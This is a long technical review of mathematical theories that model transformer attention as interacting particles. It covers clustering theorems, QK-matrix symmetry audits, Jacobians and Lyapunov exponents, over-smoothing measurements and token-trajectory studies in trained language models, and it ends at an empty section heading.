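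Only the feed-forward block is trained. It has the form Wσ(x), where σ is a fixed set of nonlinear features and W is a matrix that can differ at every depth. The attention weights are fixed and the same at every depth, and one symmetric matrix A is both the QK matrix and the value matrix. The model has infinitely many tokens, each with a little random noise. Training minimises a loss that depends on the final distribution of tokens, plus a penalty on the size of W.

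The penalty explains the long plateau. Attention clusters the tokens without adding to the penalty, while every action of the feed-forward block increases it. Attention also undoes most of the block's changes in early layers before they can affect the output. The block can therefore lower the loss with the least penalty by acting near the end.

Isobe and colleagues proved three results, under different assumptions.

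- If A has only positive eigenvalues and a single largest one, and the noise is small, the energy has exactly two minima. Each is a tight cluster, and the two lie at opposite points of the sphere.
- If the tokens start in one of these clusters and W starts at zero, a single small step of gradient descent makes them leave it near the last layers. This requires that moving the tokens away from the cluster can reduce the loss.
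- If W minimises the training objective exactly, the energy stays within C(exp(−at) + exp(−a(T − t))) of its minimum, where T is the total depth and C and a are constants. The tokens must therefore be close to a cluster in the middle layers of a deep enough network. This result also assumes that the tokens do not start too far from a clustered state and that the possible gain in loss is small relative to the penalty.

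The third result is an upper bound, so it is consistent with the tokens leaving the cluster at the end but does not prove that they do. The proof of escape covers one training step, and the evidence for the complete pattern after longer training comes from simulations.

The simulations used 64 tokens that moved on a circle and started near one of the two clusters. All three phases appeared in each of 20 runs at the standard settings. They also appeared without noise and at total depths of 40, 80 and 120. The plateau grew longer with depth, while the phases before and after it stayed the same length. Stronger noise weakened the clustering. When the tokens started at random positions around the whole circle, the three phases appeared only if the tokens gathered early around one cluster.

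These results undermine the inference that a trained model's output must be clustered because attention pulls tokens together. They are weaker evidence about language models, where training also changes the attention weights. The training problem also has only one input distribution, so the feed-forward block never needs to produce different outputs for different texts, as a language model must. A language model would lose the information it needs to do this if all texts passed through nearly the same tight cluster. Isobe and colleagues note that some real models also change their token states sharply near the last layer, but they do not claim to have explained this.

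### Do the groups carry meaning?

Bruno and colleagues interpret the heat phase of their multiscale analysis as organising tokens into "semantic groups", and the pairing phase as building higher abstractions from those groups. This interpretation does not follow from the mathematics, because the equations describe positions, not words, and the tokens in the simulations are random points.

Meaning could still enter through the tokens' starting positions. If a model's early layers place related tokens close together, attention would tighten those groups and the slow dynamics would preserve them for later layers to use. But the embedding or an earlier computation would have created the groups.

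Clusters also form when there is nothing meaningful to group. Rigollet reviews results in which tokens start almost evenly spread around a circle, and small irregularities grow into a regular pattern of clusters. The number of clusters is proportional to √β, where β sets how sharply the tokens attend, and does not depend on any property of a text.

Finding related words in the same cluster would therefore be weak evidence, especially if they were already close in the first layer. A better experiment would identify the clusters in a middle layer of a trained model and replace each token state with the average of its cluster. If the model's predictions barely changed, the cluster averages would contain most of the information that later layers use. If the predictions became much worse, the important information would lie in the differences within clusters, which should vanish according to the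 theory. Researchers would need to compare the result with averaging random groups of the same sizes and spread, since averaging very similar states does little harm in any case.

To test what a cluster means, researchers could predict how the output should change if one token's state moved from its own cluster to another, and then make that move. As a control, they could move the state the same distance in a random direction. If only the move between clusters produced the predicted change, that would support the claim that the model uses cluster membership as information.

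## Do trained weights meet the assumptions?

Several of the clustering theorems rely on an energy that the tokens climb as they move. Such an energy exists only for certain weights, and ordinary training does nothing to enforce them. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, proves that one exists under these conditions:

- The QK matrix is symmetric, so token i scores token j exactly as j scores i.
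- The value matrix equals the QK matrix. (If the states lie on an ellipsoid rather than a sphere, this needs a correction for the ellipsoid's shape.)
- There is one head, and every token attends to every other.
- The weights are the same at every depth, and the steps are small enough to count as continuous time.

No trained head will meet the first two conditions exactly. In Pythia-410M, each head's QK and OV matrices have rank at most 64. Two such matrices have about 254,000 free parameters, but only about 64,000 if they must be the same symmetric matrix. The important questions are how far trained weights are from these conditions and how that affects the tokens.

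### Two tokens that chase each other

An energy can exist even when two tokens pull on each other unequally. Suppose token 1 moves towards token 2, which stays still. The distance between them falls until token 1 arrives and stops, so that distance serves as an energy.

Token 1 can move towards token 2 without getting closer if token 2 moves away at the same speed. For example, suppose token 1 is at 0° on a circle and token 2 is at 60°, QᵀK is the identity, and V turns every vector anticlockwise by 90°. Token 2's value then points to 150°, which pushes token 1 anticlockwise, towards token 2. Token 1's value points to 90°, which pushes token 2 anticlockwise, away from token 1. Each token's own value also pushes it anticlockwise. At β = 0, both tokens move at 0.75 radians per unit of time, so the gap stays at 60°, and they return to their starting positions after 8.4 units.

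This system has no useful energy, because the tokens return to where they started, and a quantity that falls whenever they move cannot return to its old value. A quantity that stays constant throughout the cycle would technically satisfy the definition, but we couldn't use it to tell where the tokens go.

Li and colleagues had already found rotating clusters with linear attention. Mireles James proves a similar result for softmax attention with three tokens on a circle, and the same calculation works for two tokens. If V has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, tokens at the same point circle together forever, completing each lap in time 2π/κ for any QK matrix and any β. If a is positive, tokens that start close together merge into this orbit.

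Tracking only the gaps between tokens lets one ignore a shared rotation, but other behavior inconsistent with an energy function can remain. Mireles James found numerical evidence of chaos in three tokens, with tiny differences in starting position growing exponentially, using eigenvalues of −0.05 ± 2.30i, an asymmetric QK matrix and β = 1.25. These matrices were hand-picked to show behavior that is possible in attention, and it may never occur in trained heads.

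Theorists know about the gap between their assumptions and trained models. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes that learned weights need not be symmetric, but says that the symmetric part of the QK matrix should determine where tokens end up. The symmetric part of the value matrix would not be enough to determine this. For example, if V = (a, −κ; κ, a) with a positive, V keeps nearby tokens circling, while its symmetric part, a times the identity, would bring them together and stop them. More recent theory, such as *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026), still assumes symmetry.

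### How far the conditions can be relaxed

Tomihari and Karakida (2025) look for weaker conditions in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. For a single head, they allow an asymmetric QK matrix as long as the value matrix equals the QK matrix's symmetric part. They also assume that the symmetric part maps the space spanned by the text's initial token states into itself, and that the antisymmetric part adds nothing to the score between any two vectors in that space.

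This relaxes the condition less than it seems to, because the QK matrix can be asymmetric only in ways that never affect the tokens in the text. If the condition must hold for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, and the tokens' states span the whole space, then the antisymmetric part of the matrix must be zero, which is the original condition.

When a layer has several heads, each head's OV matrix must equal the symmetric part of its QK matrix, and the assumptions about the initial states apply to every head. The heads must also read from subspaces that are orthogonal to each other. In a model the size of Pythia-410M, each of the 16 heads would get 32 dimensions for queries and another 32 for keys, which would use all 1,024 dimensions. No two heads in a layer could then match on the same feature of a token. Tomihari and Karakida point out that real QK matrices also have low rank, but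 this does not make the heads orthogonal.

The multi-head result also leaves out normalisation, so token states can grow without limit and the energy can fall forever. A falling energy therefore no longer guarantees that the tokens settle. Both results are useful as mathematics, but they still assume continuous time and omit the mask and the feed-forward blocks, so they hardly make the energy more applicable to an ordinary language model.

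### An audit of query and key matrices

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measures the QK matrices of dozens of pretrained models. It compares *encoders* such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, with *decoders* such as GPT and Llama, which learn to predict the next token. The models range from the smallest BERT to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and include some image and audio models.

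Their *symmetry score* compares the two parts of a matrix M:

s = (‖symmetric part‖² − ‖antisymmetric part‖²) / ‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A symmetric matrix scores 1, an antisymmetric one −1, and a large random one about 0. The score also equals Σ MᵢⱼMⱼᵢ / Σ Mᵢⱼ², so it measures how well each entry matches its mirror image across the diagonal. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the stated range of −1 to 1. If the published scores include that factor, the true values are half as large, but the comparison between models is unaffected.)

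The *directionality score* compares the unusually large rows of the QK matrix with its unusually large columns. Each row corresponds to one coordinate of the attending token, and each column to one coordinate of the attended token. Let r be the total length of all rows that are longer than average by more than a set number of standard deviations, and c the same total for columns. The score is (r − c)/(r + c). It is −1 if only columns exceed that threshold, meaning a few coordinates of the attended token have an outsized influence on attention.

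The table gives medians across layers for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ALBERT-base | encoder | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
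| Llama 3.1 405B | decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.65 or 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.66 |

Encoders' weights are clearly more symmetric than decoders', although ModernBERT, a recent encoder, scores only slightly higher than GPT-2. The weights of two decoders, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, are no more symmetric than random matrices. Even BERT-base is far from the exact symmetry that the theorems require, since the antisymmetric part accounts for about a quarter of the sum of its squared entries.

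Directionality separates encoders from decoders less well. BERT-tiny has a more extreme score than any decoder in the audit, and Llama 3.1 405B has the same score as one of the ALBERT encoders. The appendix lists Llama 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01, and does not explain the difference. Decoders tend to have larger columns, but the score for any single model deserves some caution.

Altafini's successful test of the clustering theory used ALBERT's weights. ALBERT's QK matrices are among the most symmetric in the audit, so this result is weak evidence that the theory would work for Llama or Mistral.

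Saponati and colleagues computed one matrix per layer by adding up the QK matrices of all its heads, although no head uses this sum. If every head were symmetric, the sum would be too, so the decoders' low symmetry scores mean that they contain asymmetric heads. But a symmetric sum doesn't mean that every head is symmetric, because one head's asymmetry can cancel another's.

The sum may also explain part of the difference between decoders. All the decoders that score 0.00 in the table use grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys. In the Llama 2 family, the 7B and 13B models have separate keys for each head and score 0.12 and 0.17, while the 70B model shares keys and scores 0.02. Shared keys, or the way the audit combines heads that share them, could lower the score.

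### Why next-token training could make attention asymmetric

The score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ, so its derivative with respect to the QK matrix is xᵢxⱼᵀ. Training therefore changes the QK matrix roughly by a sum of terms

cᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

where cᵢⱼ measures how much attention from i to j would reduce the prediction error. Saponati and colleagues leave out the softmax here and treat the QK matrix as if training changed it directly, when it actually changes Q and K separately.

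Suppose a model uses "her" to help predict "lawyer" and "lawyer" to help predict "her". Each prediction contributes a term, and the two terms are transposes of each other, so their sum is nearly symmetric if their coefficients are similar. A decoder uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, so each pair of tokens in a text contributes only one of the two terms.

This explains the missing symmetry in decoders quite well. It explains the symmetry of encoders less completely, because BERT-style training hides only about 15% of the tokens at a time. Within one text, only about 15% of the terms have a mirror image, because both tokens must be hidden. Most of the symmetry would have to build up across texts, with "lawyer" hidden in one and "her" in another.

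The argument for large columns has a more serious problem, which is that its assumptions should produce large rows instead. A token that serves as context adds the matrix g xⱼᵀ, where g is a weighted sum of the states of the tokens it helps predict. Column k is g times the kth entry of xⱼ, and row m is xⱼ times the mth entry of g. Saponati and colleagues assume that xⱼ varies equally in all coordinates, while the predicted tokens vary more in some than in others. All columns then have the same expected size but the rows do not, so the largest outliers should be rows. They also derive that row lengths vary more, but then conclude that large columns are more common, which contradicts their own lemma that the more variable quantity takes extreme values more often.

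The large columns measured in decoders therefore still need an explanation. They could arise if the tokens that most often serve as context have a few coordinates much larger than the rest, since every update would then enlarge the same columns.

The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from Saponati and colleagues, who trained the same 12-layer architecture from scratch as an encoder and as a decoder, on the same data. Symmetry started near zero and rose much further in the encoder, while directionality became stronger in the decoder, whose middle layers turned strongly antisymmetric. Differences in size, age or data can't explain this result, though they complicate comparisons of pretrained models. When encoders started with exactly symmetric QK matrices, most learned faster, but training then made the matrices less symmetric. So even the objective that favours symmetry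 does not produce the exact symmetry that an energy function requires.

The proofs that use an energy already fail to apply to decoders because of the causal mask, and these results add a second reason. The results do not count against the theorems on masked attention, which mostly allow any QK matrix and depend on the value matrix instead. Saponati and colleagues did not examine value matrices, so their results do not show whether trained heads should make tokens gather or circle.

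### Jacobians when there is no energy

Without an energy, one can still ask what happens to a small change in the token states. If one step takes the state x to f(x), then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

for a small change δ. The matrix J, the *Jacobian*, contains the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. It exists for any smooth layer, whatever its weights, and can include normalisation, several heads and feed-forward blocks.

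At a fixed point, the eigenvalues of J describe how repeated steps affect a small change in the state. The change halves at every step along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, and doubles along one with eigenvalue 2. A complex pair also rotates it. If the pair has size 0.9 and angle 30°, the change shrinks by 10% and turns by 30° at each step, so after 12 steps it points in its original direction at 28% of its original size. The state oscillates as it settles. A system that follows the slope of an energy has only real eigenvalues near a fixed point, so complex eigenvalues are evidence that the system does not follow an energy.

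These eigenvalues are most informative for looped transformers. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if all eigenvalues at the fixed point are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the starting state's influence on the final state fades exponentially with the number of loops. As an eigenvalue approaches 1, the fixed point can become extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes training harder.

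Step size also affects stability. In continuous time, a pure rotation at speed ω preserves the size of the state. A discrete step of size η has eigenvalues 1 ± iηω, whose magnitude is √(1 + η²ω²), so the state spirals outwards. With ηω = 0.5, it grows about sixfold in 16 steps. Tomihari and Karakida show that rescaling the state after each step cancels this growth when all parts of the state rotate at the same speed. Normalisation therefore helps keep a looped model stable, and an analysis that omits it can predict an instability that the real model does not have.

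### Lyapunov exponents in looped models

A *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which a small change grows:

λ = (1/T) log(size after T steps / size at the start)

The maximum exponent is the growth rate of the small change that grows fastest. If it is positive, nearby states move apart exponentially, and if it is negative, they come together. At λ = 0.1, a small change grows about fivefold in 16 steps. An exponent near zero is called *critical* because small changes neither shrink nor grow quickly.

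Tomihari and Karakida measured these exponents in two kinds of looped model, each run for 16 loops. One was a single attention block that receives the original input again in every loop, and the other was AKOrN, a network of artificial oscillators. On Sudoku, only models with normalisation reached high accuracy, and their maximum exponents were slightly positive, about 0.1. Models with symmetric weights had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The exponents were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On a small collection of English text, the attention model had an exponent of 0.196 and a validation loss of 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a GPT-2 model trained for comparison.

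The evidence linking criticality to accuracy is weaker than it looks. Tomihari and Karakida estimated each exponent from 16 steps on one randomly chosen example. Because training was unstable, they trained the Sudoku models without normalisation and those with symmetric weights for only one epoch, and the others for 100. Such short training could explain these models' low accuracy, whatever their exponents.

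The other experiments avoid part of this problem. Models with one or two heads did poorly and had lower exponents, while eight heads gave the best accuracy. A penalty that pushed the model towards the multi-head energy conditions lowered both the exponent and the accuracy. But this experiment also required orthogonal weight matrices, which reduced accuracy even without the penalty. Both changes restrict what the heads can compute, so the lower exponent may be a side effect. A third change, which pushed the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1, improved accuracy, so the Jacobian is useful for engineering even if it doesn't explain how a model solves a Sudoku.

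The exponent alone is almost no help in working out what a model computes. It was slightly positive for puzzles, images and text alike, so it cannot be used to identify the task, let alone the head or token responsible. It might still help to predict whether a looped model will remain stable.

The directions in the Jacobian are more informative than its growth rates. Tomihari and Karakida took the Jacobian of AKOrN's attention during Sudoku inference and added its transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix with real eigenvalues. Nearly 40% of the token state's squared length came to lie along the eigenvectors with the largest 2% of eigenvalues. Attention weights from the start of inference were enough to reproduce most of this pattern. This suggests that the loops amplify directions that are largely fixed at the start, much like the power method in Altafini's analysis. Freezing the attention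 weights after the first loop and checking whether the model still solves the puzzle would test this.

### Layers with different weights

Most language models do not reuse a block, so they have no single Jacobian to apply repeatedly and usually no fixed point at which to evaluate it. The looped attention models also left out the causal mask, positional encoding and feed-forward blocks. Researchers can still multiply the Jacobians of successive layers for a particular text to measure how much the product stretches a small change, but the result applies only to that text and that number of layers.

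Exponents for single layers can also overstate how much a small change grows across the whole stack. Suppose one layer doubles a change in the first coordinate and halves it in the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a maximum exponent of log 2, or about 0.69, but together they leave every change as it was. Farid found a milder version of this cancellation in small Pythia models. Training made each layer stretch small changes more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned.

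For a given text, the product of Jacobians shows how a small change to one token's state at layer 5 would alter another token's state at layer 20. Patching measures the same influence directly and also works for large changes, where the linear approximation may fail. But the product of Jacobians covers all small changes at once, so researchers could use it to choose which states to patch.

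## What is measured inside trained models

The conditions in the clustering theorems are sufficient but not necessary, so token states might cluster even in models whose weights violate them. Researchers test this by running trained models on text and comparing the token states at each layer.

### ALBERT, the most favourable case

The standard picture of clustering comes from *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT XLarge v2 on a single Wikipedia paragraph and plotted histograms of the inner products between token states at several depths. The share of pairs with an inner product near 1 grew up to the 24th and last layer, and grew further when they kept applying the same block, up to 48 layers.

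The particle model predicts this clustering, but ALBERT fits the theory's assumptions better than almost any other language model. Its layers share their weights, so each one pushes the tokens in much the same way. In an ordinary model, the next layer has a different value matrix and may undo some of the push. ALBERT also has no causal mask, and it normalises the residual stream itself, which keeps the tokens close to a sphere. Even in ALBERT, the histograms include the effect of the feed-forward blocks, so they do not show that attention caused the clustering.

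In their earlier paper on clusters, Geshkovski and colleagues reported that the weights of two of ALBERT's 16 heads satisfy the conditions of the theorem that tokens converge to at most three parallel hyperplanes. But the theorem concerns a head acting alone, and tokens on the same hyperplane can still be very different, so it cannot explain a peak at 1. The earlier paper also describes each token with 128 coordinates, whereas the later paper uses 4,096 for the same model, so it is unclear whether the matrices they examined act on the full token state.

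Altafini's attention-only simulations used a smaller version, ALBERT-large. In 1,000 runs with ten tokens each, the tokens quickly became similar to one another, but by layer 24 they were still only partly aligned with the leading eigenvector. This happens because tokens can converge much faster than their shared direction turns. The leading eigenvalue is 2.07, so at a step size of 1, each layer shrinks the differences between nearby tokens about threefold. If the second eigenvalue were 1.8, for example, the component along the second eigenvector would shrink by only 9% per layer relative to the leading one. Anyone testing the theory on a complete model should therefore look for a steady turn towards the leading eigenvector, rather than expect the tokens to reach it by the last layer.

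### What the usual measures miss

Most other studies reduce the comparison to one number per layer, most commonly the average cosine similarity between tokens. Another measure is the *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which the token states spread. To compute it, one divides the singular values of the matrix of token states by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares. For example, ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10.

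Both numbers can mislead. The table gives their values for four artificial arrangements of 100 tokens.

| Arrangement | Average cosine | Average cosine after subtracting the mean state | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at right angles, with length 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 100 |
| The same, plus a shared vector of length 2 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 72 |
| All at right angles, with one token 1,000 times longer | 0 | 0.95 | 2 |
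| Two tight clusters of 50, at right angles | 0.49 | −0.01 | 2 |

In the second row, the tokens differ from each other as much as before, but they all contain a shared vector, which raises their cosine. A few coordinates that are very large in every token would also raise it. Later layers can project the shared vector away, so a high cosine does not mean that the model has lost information. Subtracting the mean state removes the effect in the second row but creates it in the third. There, the giant token dominates the mean, so the subtraction adds nearly the same large vector to all the other tokens.

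The last row contains real clusters, yet its centred cosine matches the first row's and its effective rank matches the third's. A histogram of the cosines would show the clusters, with one peak at 0 and another at 1. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports its measure of directional concentration with and without centring, to separate real collapse from a shift in the mean.

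Something like the third row occurs in real language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured six models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia-410M. In the middle layers, the first token's state became thousands of times longer, and the entropy of the singular values dropped at the same depth. The researchers proved that one sufficiently long state forces such a drop, even if the other tokens stay as different as they were. In Llama 3 8B, they then removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it normally falls to 0.02. A single token was therefore responsible for most of the apparent collapse. (The same token also attracts much of the attention.)

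A shared vector is harder to dismiss, because collapse in the particle model also comes from attention adding nearly the same vector to every token. But a feed-forward block could also add a shared vector, without any interaction between tokens. Researchers need to measure each block separately to tell these cases apart.

### Do ordinary transformers over-smooth?

*Over-smoothing* is the tendency of token states to become more similar with depth, and much of the literature treats it as an inherent defect of transformers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives the usual argument that, because softmax assigns every token some weight, repeated mixing can only bring the states closer together.

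This is true of averaging alone, but a layer also multiplies the average by the OV matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose two tokens each give weight 0.75 to themselves and 0.25 to the other. Averaging preserves what they have in common and halves the difference between them. If the OV matrix multiplies everything by 0.5, the layer multiplies the common part by 1.5 and the difference by 1.25, so the tokens become more alike. If it multiplies everything by −0.5, the layer multiplies the common part by 0.5 and the difference by 0.75, so the ratio of the difference to the common part grows by 50% at every layer. The two states end up pointing in opposite directions. The matrix of the two states then has rank one even though the tokens are as far apart as their lengths allow, so rank collapse does not always mean tokens have become alike.

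In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) derived the general version of this argument. They held the attention weights fixed and left out normalisation and feed-forward blocks. In their model, the tokens converge to the same direction if all eigenvalues of the OV matrix are positive, but not if the eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0.

Their measurements on complete models were just as mixed, so over-smoothing is common but not inevitable. Four image models trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, although the effective rank of the 12-layer ones did not fall consistently. A small image model trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth with depth, and Crammed BERT, a language model trained on a small budget, became smoother in some layers and less smooth in others.

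They also measured the change across each type of block. The table shows two of their models.

| Block | Cosine, ViT-B (images) | Cosine, Crammed BERT | Effective rank, ViT-B | Effective rank, Crammed BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +0.163 | +0.263 | −10.2 | −5.9 |
| Feed-forward | +0.005 | +0.111 | −10.3 | −6.5 |
| Normalisation | −0.061 | −0.274 | +10.4 | +6.1 |

Attention raised the average cosine in all seven unmodified models with reported figures, which is good evidence for the particle view's basic claim. However, the feed-forward blocks, which the theory omits, reduced the effective rank about as much as attention did. Normalisation raised the effective rank, perhaps because it gives all tokens similar lengths.

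Dovonon and colleagues also tested their theory by training some models with only negative OV eigenvalues, which should keep tokens apart, and others with only positive ones. On CIFAR-100, the attention blocks behaved as predicted, lowering the cosine similarity between tokens by 0.086 with negative eigenvalues and raising it by 0.052 with positive ones. On ImageNet, the result was the opposite, with a rise of 0.054 under negative eigenvalues and a fall of 0.005 under positive ones. In the language model, too, the rise was larger under negative eigenvalues. Dovonon and colleagues suggest that trained normalisation weights might explain these results, since a negative weight reverses the effect of an attention block. That is plausible, but it also means that the OV eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict whether the cosine similarity will rise or fall.

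### Current language models

More recent measurements do not show representations in language models collapsing to a point. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between representations in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models barely varied with depth, except for a drop in the last layer. The compared representations need not come from the same text, so this is only indirect evidence about clustering. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 the state changed substantially between neighbouring tokens at every layer.

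*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports a tendency towards rank collapse in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, most clearly in late layers. It measures this with the effective rank and the covariance between tokens. Both measures have the weaknesses already described, and covariance also grows when the states get longer, even if the angles between them stay the same. The finding is weak evidence that tokens attract one another, but it matters in practice because the paper uses these models to produce vectors for document search, where texts need distinct representations.

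*OrthoRank* (2025) comes closer to testing a particular theorem. In five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, later tokens became steadily more similar to the first token with depth, while the first token hardly changed. Karagodin and colleagues' theorem for masked attention with an identity value matrix predicts both results. The theorem also predicts that later tokens become similar to one another, but *OrthoRank* found no consistent trend in their similarity to the token at position 50.

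The two findings are compatible, because two tokens that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the first token can have any cosine from −0.5 to 1 with each other. They would have to be alike only if both were very close to the first token. So these models show some of the early behaviour that the theorem predicts, but not the final state. The special role of the first token might also explain the trend without any general attraction between tokens.

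### Do heads average or retrieve?

Unlike clustering, which concerns token states, the Hopfield view applies to individual heads. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues sorted BERT's heads by how many tokens it takes to account for 90% of each head's attention. A high count suggested that a head was near the fixed point that averages all patterns, and a low count that it was near a single pattern or a small group. Heads in the first layers tended to average over many tokens. Replacing some of these heads with plain averaging reduced the model's performance only slightly.

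The replacement was an intervention, and it showed that small differences between the attention weights in those heads mattered little. But the count describes only those weights, and it can suggest the wrong fixed point. In the earlier three-pattern example at β = 8, the count is two, although repeated updates would converge near one pattern. The Hopfield energy also isn't needed for this experiment, because a head with nearly equal weights already computes roughly an average.

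Measurements on newer models partly repeat the pattern. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights and found broad attention in the early layers. This phase lasted only one layer in some models and about a fifth of the depth in others. In the middle layers, many heads then concentrated on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Ramsauer's count would classify such a head as retrieving a single pattern, although it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. To be useful, a repeat of the sorting would therefore also have to measure the length of each head's output vector.

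*Deja Vu* (2023) examined three attention heads on an example sentence. Two concentrated on the words "like" and "shipping", and the third spread its attention almost evenly. The paper then proposed that heads perform one step of mean-shift clustering, an algorithm that repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of its neighbours. The comparison may be helpful, but the three heads are equally consistent with ordinary weighted averaging. To support the clustering claim, researchers would need to show that the OV matrix moves a token towards the tokens it attends to, which they cannot determine from the attention weights.

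### The path of a single token

Other researchers follow one token through the layers and study the shape of its path. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the state of the last token in 1,000 WikiText passages before each attention and feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 points per path, each with 4,096 coordinates. They describe the path as continuous and accelerating. Across passages, most coordinates were strongly correlated between successive points. The cosine between successive states rose with depth, and the distance between them grew, especially in the last third of the model.

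Much of this follows from the residual stream. Suppose every layer adds a vector at right angles to the current state and one third as long. The cosine between neighbouring states is then 0.95, even though no update builds on the earlier ones. After 24 such layers, the cosine with the starting state is only 0.28. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also found cosines above 0.95 between some neighbouring layers and interpreted them as a sign that those layers are redundant. The states also get longer with depth, which explains the acceleration, because longer states can move further at each step while changing direction less.

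A better test of smoothness compares successive steps instead of successive states. In a simulation with short time steps, each step points in almost the same direction as the last, so their cosine is close to 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, it averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. Steps further apart did not oppose each other this way. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

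Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A single differential equation with slowly changing weights does not predict such reversals, which resemble the alternating weights in Sander and colleagues' counterexample. An equation might still describe the average motion over several layers, but it would not capture how neighbouring layers affect each other.

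Fernando and Guitchounts also report that individual coordinates rotate. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and counted an average of 10.7 turns over the 64 points, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. However, any value that rises and falls circles in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while that rate is negative. The count therefore amounts to roughly one rise and fall every six points. They liken the turns to unstable periodic orbits, but a periodic orbit has to return to its starting point under a fixed rule, and Llama's rule changes at every layer.

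In their most interesting experiment, they used a single prompt, moved the state to various points on a plane, and let the remaining layers run. They chose the plane to capture as much of the variation in the states as possible. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state tended to return towards its normal path. After moves at layer 0, it often ended up far away, and moves at layer 31 left almost no layers for it to return. These results fit poorly with the abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

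An attractor would make the state recover after a disturbance, so this result is better evidence for one than a plot of undisturbed states. The evidence is still limited, because each move replaced the state with a point on the plane and erased almost everything else the state contained. A return within the plane does not show that the erased content came back. Later layers also add longer vectors, which make any earlier displacement smaller relative to the whole state even if nothing pushes the state back.

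### Can motion alone reveal an error?

If the path of a token state reflects the computation, its shape might show whether the model is reasoning correctly. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tested whether this can be detected from just the displacements between layers, which omit some of the word-specific information that stays constant with depth. For each test question, the detector had to pick the correct answer from several, using the activations that each answer produced.

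The researchers compared three detectors. The first was a linear classifier that used the state at one layer, and the second used only the displacements. The third used the displacements and two partial descriptions of the state: which of 128 regions the final state fell in, and the direction of the state at six layers. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over benchmarks left out of the detector's training.

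| Training benchmark | State at one layer | Displacements | Displacements and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Adding location to the displacement detector improved it by 7 to 12 percentage points, with similar gains on two larger Qwen models. Making the displacement-only detector four times wider did not close the gap. This is consistent with a dynamical view, in which two states can move at the same speed in different basins of attraction and end up in different places.

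However, this evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that motion "under-determines the computation". The displacement detector received what every layer added, so it lacked only the token's starting vector. In principle it could have reconstructed nearly everything else, but it did not learn to do so from one benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that location makes correctness much easier to detect, which is useful for designing detectors.

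The study also roughly locates the signal. Reading the state in the middle third of the layers gave 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for early layers and 69.5% for late ones. The study left the model unchanged, so it does not identify an attention head or test causation. On three of four factual benchmarks, choosing the answer with the highest likelihood under the model worked better than the combined detector, so using the trajectory does not always improve on using the model's output.

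### When smoothing helps

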